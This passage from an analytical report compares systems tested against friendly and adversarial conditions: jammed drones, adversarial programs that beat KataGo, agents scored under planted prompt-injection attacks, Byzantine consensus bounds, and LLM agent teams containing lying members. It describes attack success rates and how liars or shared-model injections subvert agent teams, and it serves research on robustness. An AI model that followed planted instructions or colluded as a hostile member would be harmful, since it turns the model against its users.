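| Reported | Place and conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Military tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya | At or near 100 per cent, according to Helsing |
| By early February 2026 | Combat in Ukraine | 5 hits in 14 deployments |
| June 2026 | US Army exercise in Lithuania, with jamming | 15 hits and 2 near misses in 17 flights |
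| October 2026 | Portugal, with satellite navigation fully jammed | 100 per cent, according to Helsing |

The Lithuanian figures come from Großwald's *US Army Evaluates Helsing’s HX-2 Loitering Munition at Project Flytrap in Lithuania*, which quotes the US Army's chief technology officer as saying the drone found and tracked targets "even under jamming". If the true hit rate were the same in both places, a Ukrainian result this much worse would occur by chance only about once in 300 comparisons. Jamming alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the poor result in Ukraine, unless the Russian jamming was much stronger or of a different type. Defence officials and company representatives told Defence24 that the Ukrainian data came from an earlier configuration.

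DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) describes a mission near Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine, in which several things went wrong. The crew waited for clear weather, but then the drone's motor would not start. After it took off, clouds returned, the pilot had trouble navigating and the crew aborted the test. On the next mission the crew hit a truck and credited the better weather. The commander also said that the drone, the HX-2, was vulnerable to electronic warfare, like most drones. A tester who recorded only "no hit" for the first flight could easily have blamed Russian interference for a failure caused by clouds.

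Demand for the HX-2 has since grown, according to a defence industry source cited in *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns* (Rozouvan, 2026). Some Ukrainian units praise the drone, which does not use Starlink, for reaching targets near Donetsk where other drones lose their Starlink connection. The source also said Ukrainian forces had flown thousands of missions with it since October 2025. That would be enough to calculate a reliable hit rate, but Helsing did not answer when DW asked for the current rate in April 2026.

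The American company Anduril has been more open about losing to jammers. Ukraine's security service stopped using Anduril's Altius attack drone in 2024, after drones lost communication and missed their targets, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Militarnyi's *SSU Abandons Altius Attack Drones after Failures at Front*. Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* sets out the company's reply to critical coverage. Anduril acknowledged that Altius and its small helicopter drone, Ghost, had struggled early in the war, when jamming left many drones with hit rates of 10 to 15 per cent, a figure for drones in general rather than Anduril's own. The company then redesigned Ghost, and says the new model met its standards in Ukraine and in US government tests of electronic warfare.

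### Weapons and drones that withstood jamming

The assessments that recorded Excalibur's decline also recorded a hit rate of nearly 90 per cent for the GBU-39, an American guided bomb dropped by Ukrainian aircraft. According to the assessments, the bomb did well because its small size makes it harder for Russian systems to detect and intercept. Ukraine received its first GBU-39s in November 2023 and completed the assessments by April 2024, so the figure covers six months at most. Ukrainian officials expected the weapons that were then working well to become less effective within a year.

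The bomb had a good record, but a version launched from the ground did much worse. William LaPlante, then in charge of buying weapons for the Pentagon, said an adapted weapon had failed for several reasons, including jamming, and experts identified it as the ground-launched version.

Britain's Storm Shadow missile has two navigation systems besides GPS, one of which compares the ground below with a stored map. Ukrainian officials considered it less susceptible to jamming for that reason, although Russian air defences have shot some down. The Ukrainian command also asked for old unguided rockets, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. They are less precise than guided weapons, but jamming does not affect their accuracy.

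One American drone, made by Shield AI, passed a jamming test before it went into combat. Brandon Tseng, a co-founder of the company, told GovExec (2024) that the drone flew within 1,000 metres of jammers in June 2024 and was unaffected. Sceptics in NATO and the United States pointed out that every other drone had failed this test, and insisted on a trial against the real enemy. Tseng says the drone passed that trial too, and a Ukrainian operator supported his account. The evidence still comes mostly from the manufacturer and covers only the jammers in use that summer.

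### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

The research on Go gives a cleaner comparison, because only the opponent changes. KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any human, learned mainly by playing against itself, so its usual opponent was a strong player with the same habits.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat the Go program KataGo. These programs won more than 97 per cent of their games against KataGo at settings where it plays at a superhuman level. They won by leading it into serious blunders, not by playing Go well, and human amateurs could easily beat them.

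KataGo beats the best human Go players but loses to an attacking program that an amateur can beat, so playing strength is not a single scale. An engineer who tested KataGo against increasingly strong ordinary players would have seen it win at every level, and might reasonably have concluded that weaker players were no threat.

The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs that the attackers had never trained against. Human experts could learn the method and use it to win consistently without a computer's help, so an adversary would not need a large computer to exploit the weakness once someone had found it.

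Wang and colleagues found that the central weakness persisted even in versions of KataGo trained on games against the attackers, which is the obvious defence. A defender who retested only against the old attacker could wrongly conclude that the weakness was fixed when only one line of attack had been blocked.

Every Go opponent is an adversary, and KataGo had played millions of them in training. Like the Army's shell, it had passed tests against an adversary, but not against one that specialised in exploiting its mistakes.

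### Scoring AI agents with and without an attack

Testers can make the same kind of comparison with AI agents that use tools, such as email or a web browser. They give an agent a set of tasks, then repeat the tasks after planting hostile instructions in the messages or pages the agent will read. Describing the outcome requires three figures, as two invented agents show.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
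| Tasks completed without an attack | 90% | 60% |
| Tasks completed during an attack | 70% | 58% |
| Attacks that achieve their aim | 20% | 2% |

Agent A is more useful in both conditions, but Agent B is much harder to turn against its user. The attack figure alone would be misleading, because an agent that refused every task would score zero, the best possible result. Similarly, trucks that never leave the depot would meet a safety requirement but fail a liveness requirement.

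Even if each attack is unlikely to succeed, the chance that at least one will succeed grows with the number of attempts, just as the chance of meeting a rare disturbance grows with the number of brakings. An attacker who makes 50 independent attempts on Agent B has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts may not be independent, because a trick that fails once may fail every time, and an attacker who learns from failures may do better than 64 per cent. The success rate also depends on the skill of whoever wrote the planted instructions, just as the rate in the confrontation trials depended on the skill of the hostile driver.

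### What else changed besides the adversary

The Go study and the 2014 shell tests compared the same system with and without a particular opponent. Trials and combat in Ukraine differed in many more ways. The drones at the front had different crews, targets and weather from those in the trials, and possibly different software. Neither The Washington Post nor Kyiv Post says which version of the Excalibur shell went to Ukraine, so it may not have been the one that passed in Arizona. The fall in Excalibur's hit rate during 2023 is better evidence than the contrast with Arizona, because the same army fired the shells throughout. Even then, the fighting changed when Ukraine began its counteroffensive.

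The cases also became public because someone wanted them to. Ukrainian officials discussed the confidential assessments in the hope of getting better weapons, which gave them a reason to stress failures, while manufacturers have a reason to publicise successes. Such a collection cannot be used to estimate how often a system that passes friendly tests will fail against an adversary. That estimate would require a list of systems drawn up before anyone knew how they performed. The Ukrainian assessments come closest, because they cover several weapons facing the same opponent. Their results range from below 10 per cent for Excalibur to nearly 90 per cent for the GBU-39.

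An army could measure the effect of jamming on a drone more directly by flying identical drones with the same crews over the same range, and switching on a jammer for a random half of the flights. With 32 flights in each half, it would have about a four in five chance of detecting a fall in the hit rate from 90 to 60 per cent at the usual standard of statistical significance. But this would measure only the effect of a jammer that never changes. To learn how the drone would fare against an adversary, the army would also have to let the jammer's operators see the results and change their methods between flights.

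## How many hostile members a cooperative system can bear

An adversary inside the team controls at least one of its members, for example by buying a truck with valid radio keys or by planting instructions in one program. The environment assumption for this scenario is that at most f of the n members misbehave, and the property holds as long as that is true.

The number of hostile members a system can tolerate, f, depends on the property it must maintain. A follower that keeps its gap using its own radar can do so however many members lie. The number is limited when members have to act on what others tell them. The best-studied case is agreement, where all the honest members must reach the same decision, such as whether the platoon leaves the motorway at the next exit.

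### The classic bounds

Suppose that for an unknown period there is no reliable limit on message delays, but that messages eventually begin to arrive promptly. A truck that hears nothing from a partner then cannot tell whether the partner has stopped working or its message is late. If f of the n members may have stopped, a truck can wait for only n − f votes, including its own, because the others may never come.

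- **Members that merely stop.** One group of n − f members might decide before hearing from the rest, and so might another. To keep their decisions consistent, any two such groups must share at least one member. This requires 2(n − f) − n ≥ 1, or n ≥ 2f + 1.
- **Byzantine members.** A shared member might vote to exit in one group and to stay in the other. The groups must therefore share at least f + 1 members, so that one of them is honest. This requires 2(n − f) − n ≥ f + 1, or n ≥ 3f + 1.

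Seven members can tolerate three silent failures but only two liars. With three silent failures, each group has four members, and any two groups of four out of seven overlap. With two liars, each group has five members, and any two groups share at least three, at least one of whom is honest. With three liars, each group would have four members, and the only member two groups share could be a liar.

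The number of hostile members a system can bear, f, also depends on timing and signatures. The table gives the largest f for seven members, if the honest ones must also keep to any decision they all favoured at the start.

| How members may misbehave | Every message arrives within a known time | Delays are not reliably bounded |
|---|---|---|
| They stop | 6 | 3 |
| They lie, and all messages carry signatures | 3 | 2 |
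| They lie, and there are no signatures | 2 | 2 |

If delays never settle down, no method that follows fixed rules can guarantee a decision, even when only one member may stop.

The bounds also assume that every member can message every other directly. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) summarises the older theory for networks where they can't. Agreement then requires both n ≥ 3f + 1 and a network that stays connected after any 2f members are removed. Exact agreement also takes at least f + 1 rounds of messages.

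### Why three members cannot cope with one liar

Truck A leads and orders trucks B and C to exit or to stay. B and C then tell each other what A ordered. The method must ensure that honest followers obey an honest leader and that they act alike even if the leader lies. The two cases compared here use messages without signatures.

| Who lies | A's order to B | A's order to C | What C tells B about A's order |
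|---|---|---|---|
| A | Exit | Stay | "Stay" |
| C | Exit | Exit | "Stay" |

B receives the same messages whether A or C is the liar. B has to obey A and exit when C is the liar, so it also exits when A is the liar. But when A is the liar, C receives "stay" from A and "exit" from B, and by the same reasoning C has to stay. The two honest trucks, B and C, then separate. More rounds of messages do not help, because the liar can keep its later messages consistent with its lie.

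A fourth truck, D, solves the problem. The three followers compare the orders they received and follow the majority. If A sends "exit" to two of them and "stay" to the third, all three see the same list and exit. If one follower lies about its order, each honest follower still has two true copies of the order out of three.

Signatures also solve the problem, as long as messages arrive on time. C cannot show B an order to stay unless A signed one. If A signed conflicting orders, B and C discover the conflict when they exchange their copies, and both follow the team's rule for such cases. But if C's copy might be late, B may act before it sees the contradiction.

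### Averaging headings with a liar in the group

Robots often need to agree on a number instead of a yes or no. Suppose five robots must choose a common heading. Four honest ones report 10, 12, 14 and 16 degrees, and the fifth falsely reports 100. The plain average is 30.4 degrees, far from anything an honest robot reported. If each robot drops the highest and the lowest report, 12, 14 and 16 remain, and their average is 14.

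The liar gains little by choosing a different number. Any report of 10 or below gives a result of 12, any report of 16 or above gives 14, and anything between gives a result from 12 to 14. The honest average is 13, so one liar can shift the result by at most a degree. The method fails with a second liar. If the robot that reported 16 also reports 100, the filter removes only one of the false reports and the result is 42.

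The liar can also send different numbers to different robots, so that some compute 12 and others 14. The robots then repeat the exchange with their new headings. If the honest headings in order are h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄, the results differ by at most

(h₂ + h₃ + h₄)/3 − (h₁ + h₂ + h₃)/3 = (h₄ − h₁)/3

Each round therefore cuts the disagreement to a third or less. It starts at 6 degrees and is below a tenth of a degree after four rounds. (Robots heading roughly north need a different way to average, because 350 and 10 degrees would give 180, which is south.)

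### Resilient consensus and the network it needs

In a large team each robot hears only its neighbours. The standard method for this case, which LeBlanc and co-authors analysed in 2013, goes by the initials W-MSR. Each robot repeats three steps:

1. It collects its neighbours' numbers.
2. Among the numbers higher than its own it discards the f highest, or all of them if there are fewer than f. It does the same with the lowest.
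3. It averages what is left with its own number.

*Resilient Average Consensus* (2022) explains that under this filter, unlike the simpler one, a robot discards only numbers more extreme than its own. The robot at 10 degrees would drop the false 100, have nothing lower to drop, and move to 13.

Resilient consensus means that the cooperative robots' numbers converge regardless of what the others send. No robot has to identify which others are lying. *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022) calls the final number safe if it lies between the cooperative robots' lowest and highest starting numbers, here 10 and 16.

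The method needs a network property called robustness. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of members, at least one group has a member that hears from r or more members outside its group. According to *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017), W-MSR works on a (2f + 1)-robust network if no robot has more than f malicious neighbours. Roughly, of a robot's 2f + 1 neighbours outside its group, f may be hostile and the filter may discard another f, which leaves one honest neighbour to influence it. The five robots above meet the condition for f = 1 because they all hear each other. For any two separate groups drawn from the five, the smaller has at most two members, and each of those hears at least three robots outside its group.

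The condition cannot be relaxed in general. *Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control Systems* (2022) cites a proof that for every f, some 2f-robust network fails. In *Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks*, Tekriwal, Tachna-Fram and colleagues (2022) used the proof assistant Coq to give a computer-checked proof that W-MSR and its network conditions are correct.

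The filter can prevent robots from agreeing even when none of them is lying. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) describes a well-connected network in which this happens. A small version has ten robots in two groups of five. Each robot hears the other four in its group and one partner in the other group. One group starts at 10 degrees and the other at 20. With f = 1, every robot in the first group discards the single higher number it hears and stays at 10, while every robot in the second group discards the single lower number and stays at 20. An adversary would have to remove five robots to split this network, so according to the older theory, some other method could cope with two liars. But such methods usually require every robot to know the whole network.

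The filter also discards honest readings that differ too much from the rest. If the fifth robot reports 100 because it alone has seen a cliff, the others ignore it. *Competition-Based Resilience in Distributed Quadratic Optimization* (2022) notes that no resilient method can guarantee that the team will find the true average of its members' readings. It studies an alternative in which each robot always gives some weight to its own starting number. The robots then never fully agree, but the error has a known limit even on networks that are not robust enough for W-MSR. In a simulated network where each member had three neighbours and two members were malicious, this method did better than W-MSR. This form of graceful degradation suits tasks where a nearly common number is good enough. Protocols for exact Byzantine agreement also add continuing overhead, mainly in extra messages.

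### Computing the threshold for a swarm of any size

A formula such as 3f + 1 applies to one kind of task. For a particular robot program, engineers can search for the threshold by model checking, but they may not know how many robots the swarm will have. Kouvaros and Lomuscio, in *Verifying Fault-tolerance in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*, worked out a method in 2017 that covers every size at once:

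1. They describe one normal robot, then make a second version that can also malfunction at any step. Its direction may stick, for instance, or it may miscount its neighbours.
2. They fix the share of faulty robots, such as one in four.
3. A program looks for a cutoff, which is a swarm size with the property that if the requirement holds there, it holds for all larger swarms. The model checker then needs to examine only finitely many robots.

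They tried this on Alpha, a program that keeps a swarm together. A robot that loses contact with its neighbours turns round, then turns left or right at random once it regains contact. Every working robot had to keep regaining contact forever. The swarm passed with one robot in four faulty but failed with one in three, because the group could then split and never reunite.

A year later, Kouvaros, Lomuscio and Pirovano computed the critical share directly in *Symbolic Synthesis of Fault-Tolerance Ratios in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*, instead of trying one share after another. Their program labels each state with the smallest share of faulty robots that could lead to a violation from there.

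| System | Cutoff | Smallest faulty share found to break it | Time | Time when trying each share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains sharing a tunnel | 3 | 33% | 1 s | 1 s |
| Robots carrying an object together | 2 | 50% | 16 s | 36 s |
| Alpha | 4 | 33% | 986 s | 1,980 s |

The carrying robots resemble the heading example, since each one averages the directions it receives from three neighbours. But the 50 per cent is a rough figure, because the program examined groups only up to the cutoff, which for this task meant groups of one and two robots. The only possible results were that the system breaks when half the robots are hostile, when all of them are, or never. The accompanying theorem allows an error of up to one divided by the largest group size examined, which is a half for the carrying robots and a quarter for Alpha. These percentages are therefore reliable as shares of hostile members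 that break the system, but much less reliable as limits below which it is safe. For Alpha, the earlier check of one in four provides most of the missing evidence of safety.

As with limits on disturbances, the result covers only an adversary who keeps to the listed faults. A hostile robot that broadcasts several false identities, for example, could do more damage than one with a stuck steering motor.

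Both methods fail if they find no cutoff. This is unavoidable because the general problem is undecidable, meaning no program can solve it for every system.

### Coalitions against everyone else

A different kind of analysis divides the members into a coalition and the rest. In *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems*, Berthon, Katoen and colleagues (2026) ask whether the coalition has a strategy that achieves its goal with at least a given probability, whatever the others do. To make the problem more realistic, they assume that members see only part of the situation and that nobody knows the exact probabilities of events.

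In one example, two companies share a river, and each can treat its waste water or dump it. When the water is of normal quality, it becomes good if both treat, and good or bad with equal probability if only one does. One company can therefore guarantee a 50 per cent chance of good water at the next step, even if the other is hostile. If every probability may be off by 0.05, that company can guarantee only 45 per cent, which no longer meets a requirement of 50 per cent. Together, the companies can still guarantee 95 per cent.

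What the paper proves is how hard such questions are for a computer.

| Question | Uncertain probabilities, each within a fixed margin | Any number of linked unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system reach a state with the required probability, whatever all the members do? | Solvable in polynomial time | In a class that requires reasoning about all real values of the unknowns |
| Does a coalition with limited memory have a strategy? | In NP for a single question, one level higher for nested questions | In a harder class of the same type |

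Polynomial time means the work grows moderately with the size of the model. For a problem in NP, a computer can check a proposed strategy quickly, but finding one may take exponential time with known methods. Without the limit on memory, the coalition question is undecidable. All these results are upper limits on difficulty, so faster methods may exist. Berthon and colleagues worked through examples by hand and did not build a tool.

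Their method does not count hostile members, but an engineer could use it to look for the number a system can bear. To learn whether seven members can bear two hostile ones, the engineer would check each of the 21 possible coalitions of five honest members. With twenty members, six of them hostile, there would be 38,760 coalitions to check, unless the members are interchangeable. Even if all 21 checks succeeded, they would prove less than a Byzantine protocol does, because they would show only that each pair of traitors can be defeated by some plan, which may differ from pair to pair. The honest members of a platoon don't know who the traitors are, so they need one plan that works against any pair.

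### Teams of language-model agents

Teams of language-model agents now divide up tasks such as programming. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tests how one faulty agent affects such a team, using six team designs and two models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The researchers either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or inserted mistakes into its messages.

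| Team structure | Average drop | | Task | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy (one agent judges or directs others) | 5.5% | | Translation | 4.7% |
| Flat (agents discuss as equals) | 10.5% | | Judging texts | 5.4% |
| Chain (each agent passes work to the next) | 23.7% | | Mathematics | 9.9% |
| | | | Writing code | 22.6% |

The differences between structures may reflect how many independent answers a team produces more than who reports to whom. In the chains, the faulty agent wrote the code, and the agents after it could only test or correct its work. In one of the hierarchies, the faulty agent was one of two debaters, so the judge always had a second answer. An extra agent that inspects messages, combined with instructions to challenge doubtful ones, recovered up to 96.4 per cent of the loss.

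Like the heading filter, merging several answers gives some protection against one wrong message but puts one correct warning at risk. *AgentCollabBench* (2026) tests whether instructions survive as agents pass work along. An agent that receives work from several branches tends to drop a constraint that only a minority of them carry, a problem that chains do not have. The team's structure explained 7 to 40 per cent of the variation in whether information survived.

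Newer models still struggle with wrong information from a colleague. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Perfect Teammates*, gave thirteen models 1,000 tasks in which a main agent must question colleagues who each hold private records, then choose among three candidates. In each task, one necessary colleague could misbehave in its first reply by answering for the wrong context (April's security clearance instead of March's), answering too vaguely, or not answering. The main agent could always get the right facts by asking again. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

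| Main agent | Reliable colleagues | Wrong context | Too vague | No first reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 (Tencent) | 98.8 | 91.2 | 99.3 | 96.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 96.7 | 90.7 | 95.7 | 95.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 99.3 | 74.1 | 88.5 | 99.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 98.7 | 45.8 | 77.0 | 97.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 90.4 | 11.6 | 64.6 | 87.5 |

All thirteen models did worse when a colleague gave a wrong answer than when it gave none. This matches the gap between the two classic bounds, which exists because a missing reply is obvious while a false one looks like any other. In more than half of the wrong-context tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol never asked a corrective question. Teams that score almost the same with reliable colleagues can therefore perform very differently with an unreliable one. The figures probably understate the damage an adversary could do, because the colleagues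 in these tests were only careless, and a liar would repeat the false answer when asked again.

Groups of language models can fail to agree even when every member is honest. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether groups of small language models could settle on one of their starting numbers, between 0 and 50, with nothing at stake. Without liars, 41.6 per cent of 600 runs succeeded. The larger of the two models succeeded in 75.4 per cent of runs when its instructions did not mention liars, and in 59.1 per cent when they warned that liars might be present, although none were. Adding liars to eight honest agents lowered the success rate further. These groups mostly ran out of time and rarely settled on a bad number, so the liars damaged liveness more than safety.

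Anand and Pappas ran a similar game with fifteen honest agents, again using a small model, and then added the trimming filter. A suitable method could cope with up to seven liars under the classic bound. They set the filter to remove the six highest and six lowest numbers, and ran each case ten times.

| Liars present | Runs that agreed without the filter | Runs that agreed with the filter |
|---|---|---|
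| 0 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 2 | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 4 | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The bound guarantees that some method works, but agents that simply discuss the matter are not using that method. Here the filter helped even without liars, presumably because it left the agents fewer numbers to choose between. In other runs it kept working with more than seven liars. This is consistent with the theorem, because these liars were told to push towards the extremes, which the filter removes, and were not told about the filter. Anand and Pappas note that a subtler liar could stay within the range of the honest agents' numbers.

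*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that teams of language models can cope with six bad members out of seven, well beyond the one-third limit. When every agent could talk to every other, such a team answered nine of ten mathematics questions correctly. But the "malicious" members were weaker models, such as GPT-3.5 in a team with GPT-4o mini, and were not trying to deceive anyone. The researchers had chosen questions that weaker models tend to get wrong. An agent can also check a mathematics answer for itself, as a truck can measure a gap by radar, but it cannot check what another member prefers or has privately seen. On questions about which requests are safe to answer, with a bad member at the centre of the network, the team got one in ten right.

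Zheng and colleagues improved the results by giving more weight to confident agents. One version asks each agent to state its confidence, but a real liar could state the maximum. Another estimates confidence from the model's internal activity and did much better, but to use it, a team must be able to trust the readings from every member's model, including the hostile one's.

### When the count of bad members misleads

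The threshold is a number of members, but members often fail from a common cause. Suppose each of seven trucks has an independent 1 per cent chance of being compromised. The chance that three or more are compromised, which would exceed the Byzantine bound, is about 1 in 30,000. If all seven run the same software, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an attacker finds a flaw in it, the guarantee is about 30 times as likely to fail through the shared flaw as through independent compromises. To survive the compromise of any one supplier, a seven-truck platoon can include at most two trucks from each, so it needs at least four suppliers. Teams of agents that all run on the same language model have the same weakness, since a planted instruction that deceives one agent may also deceive the others.

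One attacker may also pose as many members. If seven honest trucks accept k invented ones over the radio, the platoon has 7 + k members, k of them hostile. The bound 7 + k ≥ 3k + 1 holds only for k ≤ 3, so a single attacker can break the guarantee by inventing four trucks. Berdoz and colleagues exclude this by assuming that nobody can forge an identity. Signatures justify that assumption only if someone controls who receives keys, for example by issuing one key per registered vehicle. A platoon could also require a radar or camera sighting of each new truck.

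The hardest case is when a system has more hostile members than it can tolerate, but nothing looks wrong. Suppose that two of the five robots lie, while the filter is designed for one liar. The honest headings are 10, 12 and 14 degrees, and the liars report 17 and 18 in every round. After the first round, all three honest robots are at 14.3 degrees. Each further round moves them a third of the remaining way towards 17. They end up agreeing on 17 degrees, a heading that no honest robot proposed, although none of the reports ever looked absurd. *AgentCollabBench* warns of a similar problem in agent teams, whose final output can look correct even though an agent has silently dropped a constraint.

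Theory offers little help at that point. *Competition-Based Resilience in Distributed Quadratic Optimization* observes that most published results do not describe what happens when their conditions fail, and that checking the robustness of a large network takes too much computation to be practical. Moving robots would need to repeat that check as their radio links change.

Signed messages can expose a member that tells different partners different things, because two contradictory signed reports prove a lie. But there may be more liars than the messages expose, and the two robots above never contradict themselves. Engineers can set the filter for more liars than they expect, as Anand and Pappas did, though under the classic bound, tolerating two liars instead of one raises the required team size from four to seven. Some protocols have a fallback for when members detect trouble, but to detect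 the slow turn towards 17 degrees, the honest robots would need information from outside the group, such as a landmark that each can see with its own camera.

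## Why a system may need a separate behaviour profile for an adversary

A behaviour profile is the set of rules a system follows in a given kind of situation, and a system may have several. In ordinary traffic, a truck in a platoon might act on the leader's radio messages, keep a short gap and stop whenever it cannot determine what is ahead. If thieves are trying to halt the platoon, the same truck might rely on its own radar, lengthen the gap and keep moving until it reaches a guarded depot. In both cases, the goal is to deliver the cargo without a collision.

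A setting is one value within a profile's rules, such as a gap of 15 metres. A skill is something the truck can do, such as changing lanes, whichever rules decide when it does so. Programmers can write two profiles as one program with a branch, so the code may have no clear boundary between them. Distinguishing the two profiles is still useful in verification, because a proof about one set of rules may not cover the other.

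### What changes between profiles

| Behaviour | Benefit among cooperators | How an adversary can use it | Guarded alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting messages | Trucks brake sooner and keep short gaps | Send a false speed | Brake early because of a message, but never close the gap because of one |
| Broadcasting position | Others can steer clear | Wait in ambush | Transmit rarely |
| Giving way | Two vessels do not both push on | Push the vessel off its course | Give way only as far as safety requires |
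| Stopping when unsure | A mistake does less damage | Create doubt, then climb aboard | Reach a safe place first |
| Acting predictably | Others can plan around it | Plan an attack around it | Vary routes and times |

A vessel that stops at sea can invite seizure. In *Robotic Pawns* (2023), an essay published by the military communications association AFCEA, retired US Navy commander Clayton Robinson describes three incidents in which foreign ships took uncrewed American craft. A Chinese ship picked up an underwater glider in December 2016, and Iranian ships took three small surface vessels in August and September 2022. Both governments said they were protecting navigation, and both returned the craft. Robinson argues that a vessel that is disabled, or plausibly looks disabled, gives an adversary this excuse. A working vessel programmed to stop when unsure could also look disabled, though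 nobody has shown that such a rule played a part in these seizures.

Guarded behaviour has dangers too, because crewed ships need uncrewed ones to be predictable. Touchton recommends in *Developing and Evaluating Safe Navigation of Autonomous Ships at Sea* that autonomous ships avoid manoeuvres that would surprise or alarm the crews of nearby vessels. In June 2026 a 12-foot uncrewed boat from the company Seasats came within several hundred metres of a Chinese destroyer near the Philippines, and the destroyer changed course. Seasats' chief executive, Mike Flanigan, gives two rules in TWZ's *Chinese Destroyer’s Encounter With U.S. Drone Boat Highlights Future Rules Of Engagement*: always avoid crewed vessels, and follow the international collision regulations wherever possible. If the boat had hidden its position and swerved unpredictably, the destroyer's crew might have taken it for an attacker,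 since Ukraine has hit Russian warships with similar craft.

### The argument for two profiles

The case for a separate profile runs as follows:

1. Some behaviour that works best among cooperators can be exploited.
2. Behaviour that resists exploitation costs something when no adversary is there.
3. Adversaries are present only some of the time.
4. Therefore a system with one fixed profile does worse than a system with two.

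The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because it also requires that the system can identify which situation it is in and that the benefits of having two profiles outweigh the drawbacks.

### How an adversary exploits cooperative behaviour

Under the collision regulations, when the paths of two motor vessels cross, the one that has the other on its right must give way, usually by turning right and passing behind. A hostile boat could exploit this rule by repeatedly approaching an uncrewed vessel from the right. Suppose the uncrewed vessel travels at 5 metres per second, and each encounter makes it turn 60 degrees to the right for two minutes. In that time it moves 300 metres along its route, instead of 600, and 520 metres sideways. If it never gets the chance to turn back, ten encounters push it 5.2 kilometres off its route, perhaps into waters where the hostile boat's owners want it.

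The regulations do allow for vessels that break them, by requiring a crew to do whatever is necessary to avoid an imminent collision. The Maritime Executive's *Autonomous Ships Can Use COLREGs Effectively* reports sea trials in which an uncrewed vessel acted on its own to avoid a collision when the vessel that should have given way did not respond properly. But in the example, the hostile boat's operator isn't trying to cause a collision. A test that counted only collisions would show no failure, even though the vessel under test would never complete its mission.

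An attacker may not need a boat to interfere with a ship's course. In a ship simulator, researchers fed fictitious vessels to an automatic collision-avoidance system to force the ship onto a track of the attacker's choice.

The best measurements of exploitation come from computer servers. *Making Byzantine Fault Tolerant Systems Tolerate Byzantine Faults* (Clement, Wong and colleagues, 2009) reports tests of five protocols that let a group of servers act as one reliable server even if one of them is Byzantine. These protocols rely on the agreement thresholds described earlier. Users' programs, called clients, send requests, and the servers agree on the order in which to carry them out. Four of the protocols already existed, and Clement and colleagues built the fifth, Aardvark, to keep working well under attack. The table gives requests completed per second.

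| Protocol | No faults | One faulty client | One client floods the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zyzzyva | 65,999 | 0 | Crash |
| PBFT | 61,710 | 0 | Crash |
| Q/U | 23,850 | 0 | 23,110 |
| HQ | 7,629 | Not measured | 4,470 |
| Aardvark | 38,667 | 38,667 | 7,873 |

In PBFT and Zyzzyva, a client proves its identity by attaching a separate code for each server, because these codes take much less computation than a digital signature. In the attack, the faulty client attached a valid code for the lead server and invalid codes for the others, so the leader accepted the request and passed it on, but the other servers could not verify it. Both protocols are designed to recover from this, but the PBFT implementation kept replacing its leader, and the Zyzzyva implementation had an incomplete recovery procedure.

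In that column, Q/U fell to zero because honest clients sent conflicting requests, without any attacker involved. HQ's prototype lacked the code to handle the bad request. Q/U resisted the flood in the table better than Aardvark did, but a flood of connection requests crashed Q/U.

A hostile leader can do damage while appearing merely slow. When PBFT's leader delayed its messages by 10 milliseconds, throughput fell to 4,853 requests per second, and the delay was too short to make the other servers replace the leader. The same delay reduced Aardvark's throughput by about 3 per cent. Aardvark's servers set a minimum throughput based on the best of recent leaders, gradually raise it, and replace a leader that falls below it.

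The slides for *Making Byzantine Fault Tolerant Systems Tolerate Byzantine Failures*, by Clement, Marchetti and colleagues, also include results for a faulty server that is not the leader. With this fault, Q/U completed about 19,000 requests per second, Aardvark about 11,000, PBFT 250 and Zyzzyva none.

All four older protocols were designed to tolerate Byzantine members, and Clement and colleagues accept that such protocols can stay safe under attack. Their attacks stopped the protocols from making progress, as with the vessel that never arrives.

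### What protection costs when nobody attacks

Without faults, Aardvark completed 41 per cent fewer requests than Zyzzyva. Most of the slowdown came from signatures, which Aardvark requires so that all servers agree on whether to accept a request. A version without signatures reached 57,405 requests per second. Regularly replacing the leader slowed Aardvark much less, since a version without this feature reached only 39,771 requests per second.

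Users may notice little of this. These tests used empty requests, so the servers spent nearly all their time on agreement. Clement and colleagues calculate that if each request also took 100 microseconds to execute, a protocol with twice PBFT's agreement overhead would complete only about 12 per cent fewer requests.

Protection can require an even smaller sacrifice in performance. In *Planning Not to Talk*, Karabag, Neary and Topcu (2022) simulated two robots that must reach separate targets through either of two narrow valleys without coming too close to each other. The lower valley is shorter, and the upper one passes a lake that a robot may slip into. A plan that assumes working radio sends both robots through the lower valley, where they must keep telling each other their positions and take turns. A second plan sends them through different valleys.

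| | Radio works | No radio |
|---|---|---|
| Plan that assumes radio | 99% succeed | 82% succeed |
| Plan that needs little coordination | 97% succeed | 97% succeed |

The researchers' software found the second plan by maximising the chance of success minus a penalty for dependence between the robots. The penalty measures how much one robot's movements reveal about the other's. When the radio fails, each robot simulates its partner and acts on the simulated position. Having only a simulated position matters less if the two robots are in different valleys.

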